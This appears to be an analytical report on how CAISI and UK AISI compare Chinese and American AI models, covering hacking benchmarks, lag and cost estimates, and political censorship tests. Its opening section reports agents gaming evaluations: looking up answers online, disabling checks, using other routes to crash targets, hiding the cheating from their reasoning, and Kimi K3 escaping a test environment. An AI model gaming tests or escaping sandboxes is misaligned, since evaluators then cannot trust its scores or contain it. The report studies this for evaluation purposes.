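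Successful cheating was fairly rare. Agents found answers online in 0.3% of the records for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-Bench Verified, they cheated by looking up later versions of the software in 0.1% of records and by disabling checks in 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit a known software flaw. Some agents there crashed the target by other means instead of exploiting the flaw. Human reviewers confirmed the cases, but the tool may have missed others, so these rates are minimums.

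The cheating that CAISI found would mostly have raised American models' scores. On Cybench, CAISI caught only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 using online answers, and found no cases for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. On CVE-Bench, the models that cheated successfully were from OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't show that American models are more prone to cheating, because CAISI had run the models different numbers of times and the more capable agents may have been better at it. But an evaluator who checked only the foreign model's records would have missed most of the cheating.

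Later models seem to cheat more often. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. UK AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Chinese models cheat too. According to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), the American security firm Frontier Security found that Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government testing environment. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) adds that Kimi K3 escaped to find a benchmark's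 answers online.

CAISI has changed its own tests in response. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. It also states the rules more clearly in its prompts. The old CVE-Bench instructions forbade looking up vulnerability details online but didn't require the agent to exploit the flaw being tested. The new instructions require this and warn that other methods will count as failure.

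The review also revealed that CAISI had been running SWE-Bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, which made the comparison unequal. CAISI only noticed when it read their records. A published specification for each benchmark would prevent this. Evaluators should also publish a cheating rate beside each model's score, which CAISI didn't do for DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2. Still, the rates it found in 2025 were far too low to explain a gap of 34 points.

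### Kimi K3's hacking ability

The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 used two very different measures. One of them, ExploitBench, examines in detail the skill of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It contains 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, all reported since the start of 2024. The agent gets a vulnerable copy of the engine, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any code it chooses on the target (arbitrary code execution).

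A program marks the attempts by running them against untouched copies of the software. It uses fresh random values each time, so an agent can't pass by printing a memorised answer. Unlike PortBench, the whole benchmark is public, so Moonshot could repeat the test, but later models could also train on it.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in the test by UK AISI and CAISI, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The score counts milestones, and the first few are fairly easy, so 32% doesn't mean that Kimi K3 completed a third of the attacks. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20.

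GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the same comparison. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% in its own report, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and the joint report doesn't explain the change. Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is therefore less certain than it looks, but the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is far too large for such a discrepancy to matter.

"The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated corporate network, tests whether an agent can sustain an attack over many steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 had therefore done less than 17/32 of the work when it reached step 17.

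Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The two best closed models in earlier tests had succeeded in six and seven out of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but one success is enough to show that it can complete the attack. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

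Real networks are often harder to attack than "The Last Ones", which has no active defenders or defensive software and doesn't penalize an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure that a route through the network existed, which a real attacker can't assume. A model that completes the range might be caught early in a well-defended company. Since every model faced the same simplified network, these omissions matter less for the ranking, unless some models would set off many more alarms than others.

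The security company Irregular found a similar pattern. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved some tasks in CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on the benchmark at the end of 2025, and the first closed models began to solve its tasks in early 2026. Irregular still saw a clear advantage for the strongest closed models on the hardest tasks.

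The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, might explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly at building attacks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain little hacking material for another company to copy. The test results are consistent with this, but they would look the same if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 less on such tasks, so they can't show whether it distilled Claude.

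### Moonshot's claim to have removed a capability

Three months later, in October 2026, Moonshot made the opposite kind of claim when it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued. It traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

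Moonshot then compared the two versions on its own unpublished test. The agent had to build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, with three attempts at each. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, and Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7%.

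Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison like this, which few developers do. But the reduction was modest, and the released model was still far better at building attacks than its predecessor. The test may also have been very small, since all four scores exactly match a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. Larger tests could give the same percentages, but if there were only 21 tasks, the filtered model solved just two fewer, a difference that chance could easily cause. Moonshot would need roughly 200 tasks to distinguish 81% from 90.5% reliably.

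UK AISI tested the published weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger security measures than its older ones. It reported in December that the model performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, and called Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model completed the hardest range.

UK AISI's finding doesn't strictly conflict with Moonshot's claim. Moonshot compared the released model with a version that only Moonshot has, while UK AISI compared it with another company's model. Kimi K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 and still be weaker than it would have been with the security data. The tests also measure different skills. Moonshot's focuses on building an attack from a known flaw, while a range also requires planning and persistence over a long task, both of which ordinary training in coding and tool use would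 improve.

According to Maier, Moonshot filtered the data because it didn't want open-weight models to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and the company said that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. UK AISI's finding of a tie with Mythos 5 is compatible with that aim, because UK AISI notes that Anthropic has a more capable model. Constantin instead describes the aim as not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By that standard, UK AISI's finding suggests that Moonshot failed.

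The most direct test would compare the filtered and unfiltered versions on a third-party benchmark, with the same scaffold and budget. ExploitBench would suit this well because it is public, so an evaluator could run it on Moonshot's servers without revealing private questions, and its 16 milestones would show smaller changes than a pass-or-fail test. The evaluator should also give both versions ordinary coding tasks. If the filtered version did worse at those too, Moonshot would have weakened the model generally instead of removing a particular skill.

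That comparison needs Moonshot's cooperation. It also wouldn't show how easily someone could restore the ability, which matters more once anyone can download the weights. An evaluator can test this without Moonshot's help by retraining two copies of the released model, one on security material like the data Moonshot removed and the other on the same amount of ordinary code, then giving both the same hacking tests. The second copy is necessary because any extra training in coding might improve the scores.

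If a small amount of security material greatly improved only the first copy, the filtering would offer little protection against a group that could afford the retraining. If the improvement took a lot of data and computing, the filtering would be a useful barrier even though the released model is already very capable. The evaluator would have to find its own substitute for the removed data, and retraining a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters would be expensive. It should publish the cost with the scores, since an attacker would have to pay it too. It should also keep the retrained weights private.

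## Comparing models by months of lag and by cost

Officials can't do much with a table of benchmark scores, so evaluators often convert the scores into months of lag. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, but other estimates start at about two months. Evaluators also compare cost. By one official comparison, V4 Pro costs roughly as much as its American rival, and by another it is about 45 times cheaper. Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests and reference models, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how they were produced.

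### Turning scores into points

CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method developed for human exams. It treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub>, task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

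A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the models' recorded results. If every model had attempted every task, this would rank the models in the same order as their (weighted) total scores. The method is useful because the models did not all attempt the same tasks. CAISI's chart covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and the older models were never run on some of the newer benchmarks.

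The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, which here equals $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. When we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels out:

$$\frac{\text{odds}_a}{\text{odds}_b} = e^{\theta_a - \theta_b}$$

On CAISI's ability scale, a given lead multiplies the stronger model's odds of solving a task by the same factor on every task. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds by 10, as in chess Elo ratings.

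GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The 460-point gap gives an odds ratio of 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's should be 14 to 1, or a success rate of about 93%. On a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. On one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, and the two models would look nearly equal.

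CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight, and splits that weight equally among the benchmarks in the domain. This keeps a benchmark with hundreds of tasks from outweighing one with 30, but it makes the result depend on how CAISI groups benchmarks into domains. In V4 Pro's results, ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it carries as much weight as the three mathematics contests together.

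### Turning points into months

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line through each country's frontier models. A model counts as frontier if its ability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country. In the GLM-5.2 report, the lines start at the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering.

The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. If the American line rises by 50 points a month and the Chinese line is 400 points below it, the lag is 400 ÷ 50, or eight months. A simpler method is to find an American model of about the same ability and compare release dates. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so the two methods gave the same result.

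The same gap in points means a shorter lag when the leader is improving faster, and American progress doesn't seem to have followed a straight line. If GPT-5 had about 800 points in August 2025, the American frontier gained about 200 points, or about 33 a month, in the six months to Opus 4.6, which had 999. It then gained another 261, or about 100 a month, in the eleven weeks to GPT-5.5. CAISI draws a 95% confidence band around each trend line, but it calculates the band by assuming that the true trend is straight.

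A lag also measures how old the matching American ability is, not how long Chinese developers will take to reach the current American level. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that its lag figures couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps in hacking ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro's tie with Mythos 5 a few months later suggests that open-weight models could, and UK AISI concluded in December that the gap had "broadly held".

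### Where the assumptions are weak

CAISI's statistical model treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. In practice, some tasks separate them poorly, such as multiple-choice questions that a weak model can guess and faulty tasks that reject correct answers. A more flexible statistical model would give each task its own slope, *a<sub>j</sub>*, and set the probability of success at σ(*a<sub>j</sub>*(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)). CAISI chose the version without separate slopes because it is simple and predicts results well.

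It also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. If so, GPT-5.5's advantage over V4 Pro, measured in odds, should be similar on every benchmark. CAISI's published scores give odds ratios of about 5 on CTF-Archive, 4.5 on PortBench and 4.4 on ARC-AGI-2, but only 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, 1.3 on FrontierScience and 1 on PUMaC, one of the mathematics contests.

None of these ratios is near 14, but that doesn't refute the model. A benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with hard tasks that neither solves, which pulls the ratio for the whole benchmark towards 1. The wide spread between the ratios is a bigger problem for the model. Some benchmarks may have more tasks at the extremes, but it looks as if V4 Pro is close to GPT-5.5 at some kinds of work and far behind at others.

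The lag therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests, so on mathematics alone it would be less than three months behind. On PortBench it trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points and GPT-5.5 by 34, so its lag there must be longer. The eight-month figure is an average over abilities with quite different lags.

Easy tests also provide little information about the gap. In this kind of statistical model, the information from one question is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. That product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.04 when *p* is 96%. The mathematics contests, where both models scored at least 96%, therefore can't show much about which is stronger.

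A change in the benchmark suite may explain some of the drop in CAISI's lag estimates, from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI lists both models, and seven points higher on CTF-Archive. Between the two evaluations, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench. CAISI could check how much this change matters by estimating both models' ability with each suite.

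Missing scores are a smaller concern. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score of 32% on CTF-Archive from a subset of the puzzles. An IRT model can estimate ability from the attempted puzzles, then use the difficulty of the others to predict success on them. The prediction will be good if the same puzzles are hard for V4 Pro as for other models. Estimation is riskier when a whole kind of task is missing, as with Kimi K3, whose cyber ability the evaluators estimated from browser flaws alone.

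Statistical error matters less than any of this. The estimate of V4 Pro's ability has a 95% margin of error of 28 points, less than one month of American progress even at the slower rate of 33 points a month.

Release dates only roughly show when a country reached a given ability. If American companies hold back strong models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than the measured one. If both hold models back for the same length of time, the errors cancel.

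Chinese models often have two release dates. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. The October date is better for comparing countries' technical progress, but the November date matters more to network defenders because Moonshot cannot control who uses the model once the weights are released.

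### Why the estimates differ

The clearest way to compare methods is to apply them to the same models. CAISI and UK AISI both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares these two models with closed models on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
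|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months (matches Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (matches GPT-5.4) |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months (matches Opus 4.5) | 4 months (matches Opus 4.6) |
| UK AISI, long simulated attack | More than 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) | Just under 7 months (matches Opus 4.5) |
| CAISI, cyber | No result | 4 months (matches Opus 4.6) |
| CAISI, overall | 8 months (matches GPT-5) | 6 months (matches GPT-5.2) |

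UK AISI's short tasks and long attack lead to different conclusions about both models. The 70 short tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacking websites. A technically minded novice could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels.

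On the long attack, "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Opus 4.6 at first. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but stalled at step 11. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even at release. UK AISI gives the long attacks less weight, but its headline of "4 to 7 months" still understates V4 Pro's lag, which was more than seven months on this attack.

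The low figures from the Artificial Analysis index are probably due partly to its tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that open-weight models tend to do worse relative to closed ones on private benchmarks. The rule for matching models also matters, and Epoch AI's own estimate shows how much.

#### When the clock starts

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. It measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical framework behind the index. Like CAISI's method, the framework puts models on one scale even if they haven't taken the same tests.

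For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and looks for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule is lenient because it counts a statistical tie as catching up, so an open-weight model can match a closed one that has a higher score. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

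The rule also measures lag from when the frontier passes a given level, not from when it first reaches it. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the index. That is slightly above GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out in August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out in November. Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind if measured from GPT-5's release, but five months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's. Because the frontier advances in steps, two careful analysts can use the same scores and get lags that differ by three months.

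The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first public closed model to match or exceed each open-weight model's score on another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither its score nor the closed model's had changed.

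A country's lag grows by one day every day until it releases a better model. If its best model is two months behind at release and the successor takes three months to appear, the lag grows to five months by then. If the successor is also two months behind at release, the average lag is about three and a half months. Estimates made on release day, such as those in the table, are therefore lower than the average over time would be using the same method.

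#### Comparing openness instead of countries

CAISI compares China with the United States, while UK AISI, Epoch AI and Raschka compare open-weight models with closed ones. Their estimates of the lag are similar because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. But Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. By this measure, the United States trails China by about three months in open-weight models, although it leads in closed ones.

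Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. The estimate is close to Epoch AI's, so there is no obvious sign that advocacy biased it. Still, Mozilla has an interest in showing a small gap, as CAISI's department does in showing a large one.

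#### Whether the gap is closing

UK AISI reported that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly, from an average of 3 months between 2023 and October 2025 to 4 months in early 2026. Both could be right, since they measured different abilities. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an overall estimate of 4–8 months, based on other organisations' data.

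UK AISI has suggestive but thin evidence that the gap is narrowing. It published results for only two open-weight models from 2026, the two ranges overlap, and a single release can move the figure by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to a low of 2.2 months for V4 Pro, then rose to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

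Later estimates don't show the cyber gap narrowing further. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Fasano and colleagues mention that CAISI had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cyber. Kimi K3.1 Pro's tie with Mythos 5 implies a lag of about four months if measured to Kimi's launch, or five if measured to the release of its weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of a very different skill, reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

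Comparisons over several years are also difficult because old tests become too easy for new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. SemiAnalysis therefore divides its history of open models into eras and looks at the benchmarks that defined the frontier in each. CAISI keeps older tests in its statistical model, including Cybench and CVE-Bench for hacking, so that AI models tested on both old and new benchmarks can link the two. This gives a continuous scale, but an error in the older links would carry through to later scores.

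Over 2026 as a whole, leading Chinese models were about two to four months behind on public composite scores and about four to seven months behind on hacking. CAISI's overall estimates were six to eight months. A government planning its network defences should use the hacking figure and prepare for the lower end of the range. A government assessing whether Chinese models could replace American ones for long, complicated work should give more weight to tests like PortBench and the simulated attacks.

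### GLM-5.2's two scores on ExploitBench

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July.

If the later score was as precise as CAISI's first one, a change this large would arise by chance about one time in 25.

Refusals are an unlikely cause, since GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI checked for this on ten of the tasks. A difference in set-up is a more plausible cause. CAISI had rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, switched on a setting called AutoNudge, and allowed 300 messages per task. The joint report gives neither the scaffold nor the message limit for its ExploitBench runs, so either may have differed. The two institutes may also have added new runs or combined their results.

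The discrepancy makes little difference to GLM-5.2's place in the rankings. The change from 21.4% to 24%, converted directly to odds, is about 26 points on CAISI's scale, or less than a month of American progress. The discrepancy matters more for the comparison with Kimi K3, which scored 32%. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is about 70 points using the later score of 24% and about 95 using the earlier 21.4%.

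The two reports that CAISI wrote alone don't have this problem. V4 Pro's rounded scores match in the May and July reports on all eight benchmarks they share, probably because CAISI reused the same runs. Evaluators could avoid the problem by publishing each score with version numbers for the benchmark, scaffold and budget, and explaining any change.

### What the models cost

In September 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". Its evidence was that one of the four American models it tested cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1, for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. That is useful to a buyer, who needs only one cheaper alternative, but it doesn't show that American models were cheaper in general.

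By May 2026 the result had reversed. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across the seven. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after excluding those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

Excluding models on price removed the American models that would probably have made V4 Pro look cheapest. That is reasonable if the question is whether a buyer can find an American model that is as good and as cheap. GPT-5.4 mini and V4 Pro also had similar overall ability, scoring 749 and 800 points. But the result can't support a claim about the price of American models as a whole.

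UK AISI matched models on hacking ability instead and got a very different result. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. In another pairing, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The V4 Pro result differs from CAISI's largely because UK AISI compared the model with an expensive flagship from five months earlier, while CAISI compared it with a small, cheap model from the previous month. Old flagships are a natural choice for measuring lag, but they make a new model look cheaper than it would against current rivals.

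#### Prices and patterns of use

Even with a fixed pair of models, the cheaper one depends on the work. CAISI used these prices, in dollars per million tokens:

| | New input | Repeated input (cached) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

At these prices, an agent task that reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads 9.8 million cached ones and writes 300,000 would cost about $1.53 with V4 Pro and $2.24 with GPT-5.4 mini. Summarizing a document, with 100,000 new input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, would cost about 19 cents with V4 Pro and 10 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. The models may also use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so a model with low prices can still be expensive if it reasons at length.

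Prices also change quickly. UK AISI estimated in July that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost $1.19 with V4 Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the prices CAISI used in May, 100 million tokens would have cost at least $1.45 with V4 Pro, even if all were cached input. DeepSeek presumably cut its prices in between.

Chinese models are not always so cheap. Willison reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Its output price was almost three times V4 Pro's in May.

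List prices may also differ from what an evaluator or customer pays. UK AISI used the developers' advertised prices in its comparison but ran the open-weight models elsewhere. An organisation that hosts a model itself pays for computers and staff instead of tokens, and its cost per task depends on how heavily it uses the computers.

#### Counting the failures

CAISI and UK AISI each compared cost per task only on tasks that both models solved. This keeps a model from looking cheap because it stops early, but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while another costs $2 and succeeds 95% of the time. On the tasks that both solve, the first looks half as expensive. But the average cost per success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, is $2.50 for the first model and about $2.11 for the second.

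The restriction also favours easy tasks, which both models are likely to solve. A buyer with easy work should use the cheaper model. The comparison provides very little information about work near the limit of what the weaker model can do, and price is irrelevant beyond that limit because the weaker model can't do the work.

UK AISI's cost figures for the simulated attack have a related problem, because they give the price of using the whole token budget, whether or not the attack succeeds. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 for roughly half the money, so it was better value. V4 Pro cost $1.19 but didn't get as far, and the figures don't show how much it would cost to match the other two, or whether it could.

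Evaluators should therefore publish the cost per success, including all failed attempts, and compare each foreign model with both the cheapest domestic model of similar ability and the best domestic model. Costs on realistic tasks would also help. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Evaluators could run the same task with a closed model and count both models' failures to show how much an attacker saves by using the open-weight one.

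## Testing for political censorship and state narratives

Political answers are harder to mark than hacking tasks, where an evaluator can check whether the attack worked. People disagree about what a good political answer is, and a single score can mix several kinds of behaviour. In September 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as American models did. DeepSeek's models probably do echo more of them, but the ratio compares two small percentages, and the benchmark measures only bias in China's favour.

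### Refusing, omitting, misstating and taking sides

A model can fail to give a frank answer about Chinese politics in four ways. It may refuse to answer, omit important facts, repeat a false official claim as true, or take the government's side on a question of values, such as whether stability justifies censorship.

Refusals, omissions, false claims and opinions affect users differently. A refusal is obvious, so the user can look elsewhere, but they may not notice an omission or a false claim. A user can recognise an opinion and disagree with it, at least if the model also gives the facts.

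The categories are hard to separate in practice. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a Chinese model that answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. That omission serves the Chinese government. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. This is false, but it doesn't match the government's account of Liu, so it may be a weak model's guess. Pan and Xu count both answers as completely inaccurate. Non-Chinese models got 6–10% of answers completely wrong, which gives some idea of how often ignorance is the cause.

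### How official views get into a model

The first possible source is the training data. Chinese internet text contains a lot of state media and lacks much of what censors have removed, and American developers train on some of it. A study in Nature, reported in Fortune by Osmonbekov (2026), found evidence that training data includes Chinese state-controlled media and that this influences models' answers. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

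The second source is deliberate training to meet Chinese rules. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba helped draft it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of it by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 types of risk. Many, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to any American safety team, but the list also includes inciting separatism, undermining national unity and harming the national image.

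| What the standard asks for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Test questions covering all 31 risks | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 500 |
| Keywords for detecting banned content | At least 10,000, updated weekly |
| Answers free of the listed risks | At least 90% |
| Illegal or "unhealthy" content in a data source | No more than 5% |

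The questions that a model should not refuse cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. A developer therefore can't comply by making the model refuse all political questions, and has to teach it acceptable answers. This may explain a result from the American testing company Vals AI. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions.

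The 90% requirement applies to the model's raw output, so a company that relied only on a filter would fail it. This encourages companies to train the restrictions into the weights, which users abroad then download. The tests must also cover every language the service supports, including English.

It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these requirements. The standard covers services offered to the public, not weights published for foreigners, and the question banks appear in an appendix of reference methods. CSET doubts that China can enforce the more stringent measures. But registration is a real hurdle, because AI services must register with China's internet regulator before public launch. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, published by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports this rule and says that 611 services had registered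 by November 2025.

The third possible source is a filter on the developer's own service, which an evaluator can rule out by testing the downloaded weights.

Evaluators will find it harder to tell whether a model's censorship comes from its training data or from deliberate training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to DeepSeek R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that triggered censorship in R1. V3 censored only 13.4% of them, which suggests that DeepSeek added most of R1's restrictions later. But the test used only prompts that R1 censored, so almost any other model would have looked less censored. A fairer comparison would also include prompts that V3 censors.

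Pan and Xu compared models' censorship across languages and topics. If Chinese training data were the main cause of censorship, a model should censor much more in Chinese than in English. Models did censor more in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering questions about China. Both results point towards deliberate restrictions, although Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the restrictions.

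Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and in Alibaba's Qwen3 and associated it with alignment to the Chinese government. The researchers strengthened and weakened the pattern in small steps and graded the models' answers to 30 sensitive questions at each step. Such experiments test whether the pattern causes the behaviour.

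### CAISI's narrative benchmark

CAISI asks each model open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. For every question, it has a list of official Chinese narratives. A grader model reads the answer and marks the narratives that it endorses. The model's score is the average share that it endorses:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{k_q}{n_q}$$

where *Q* is the number of questions, *n<sub>q</sub>* is the number of narratives listed for question *q*, and *k<sub>q</sub>* is the number that the answer endorses.

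CAISI's announcement of the DeepSeek results gave only the four-to-one ratio. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 endorsed 5% of the narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights locally, so a filter on DeepSeek's service can't have caused the difference.

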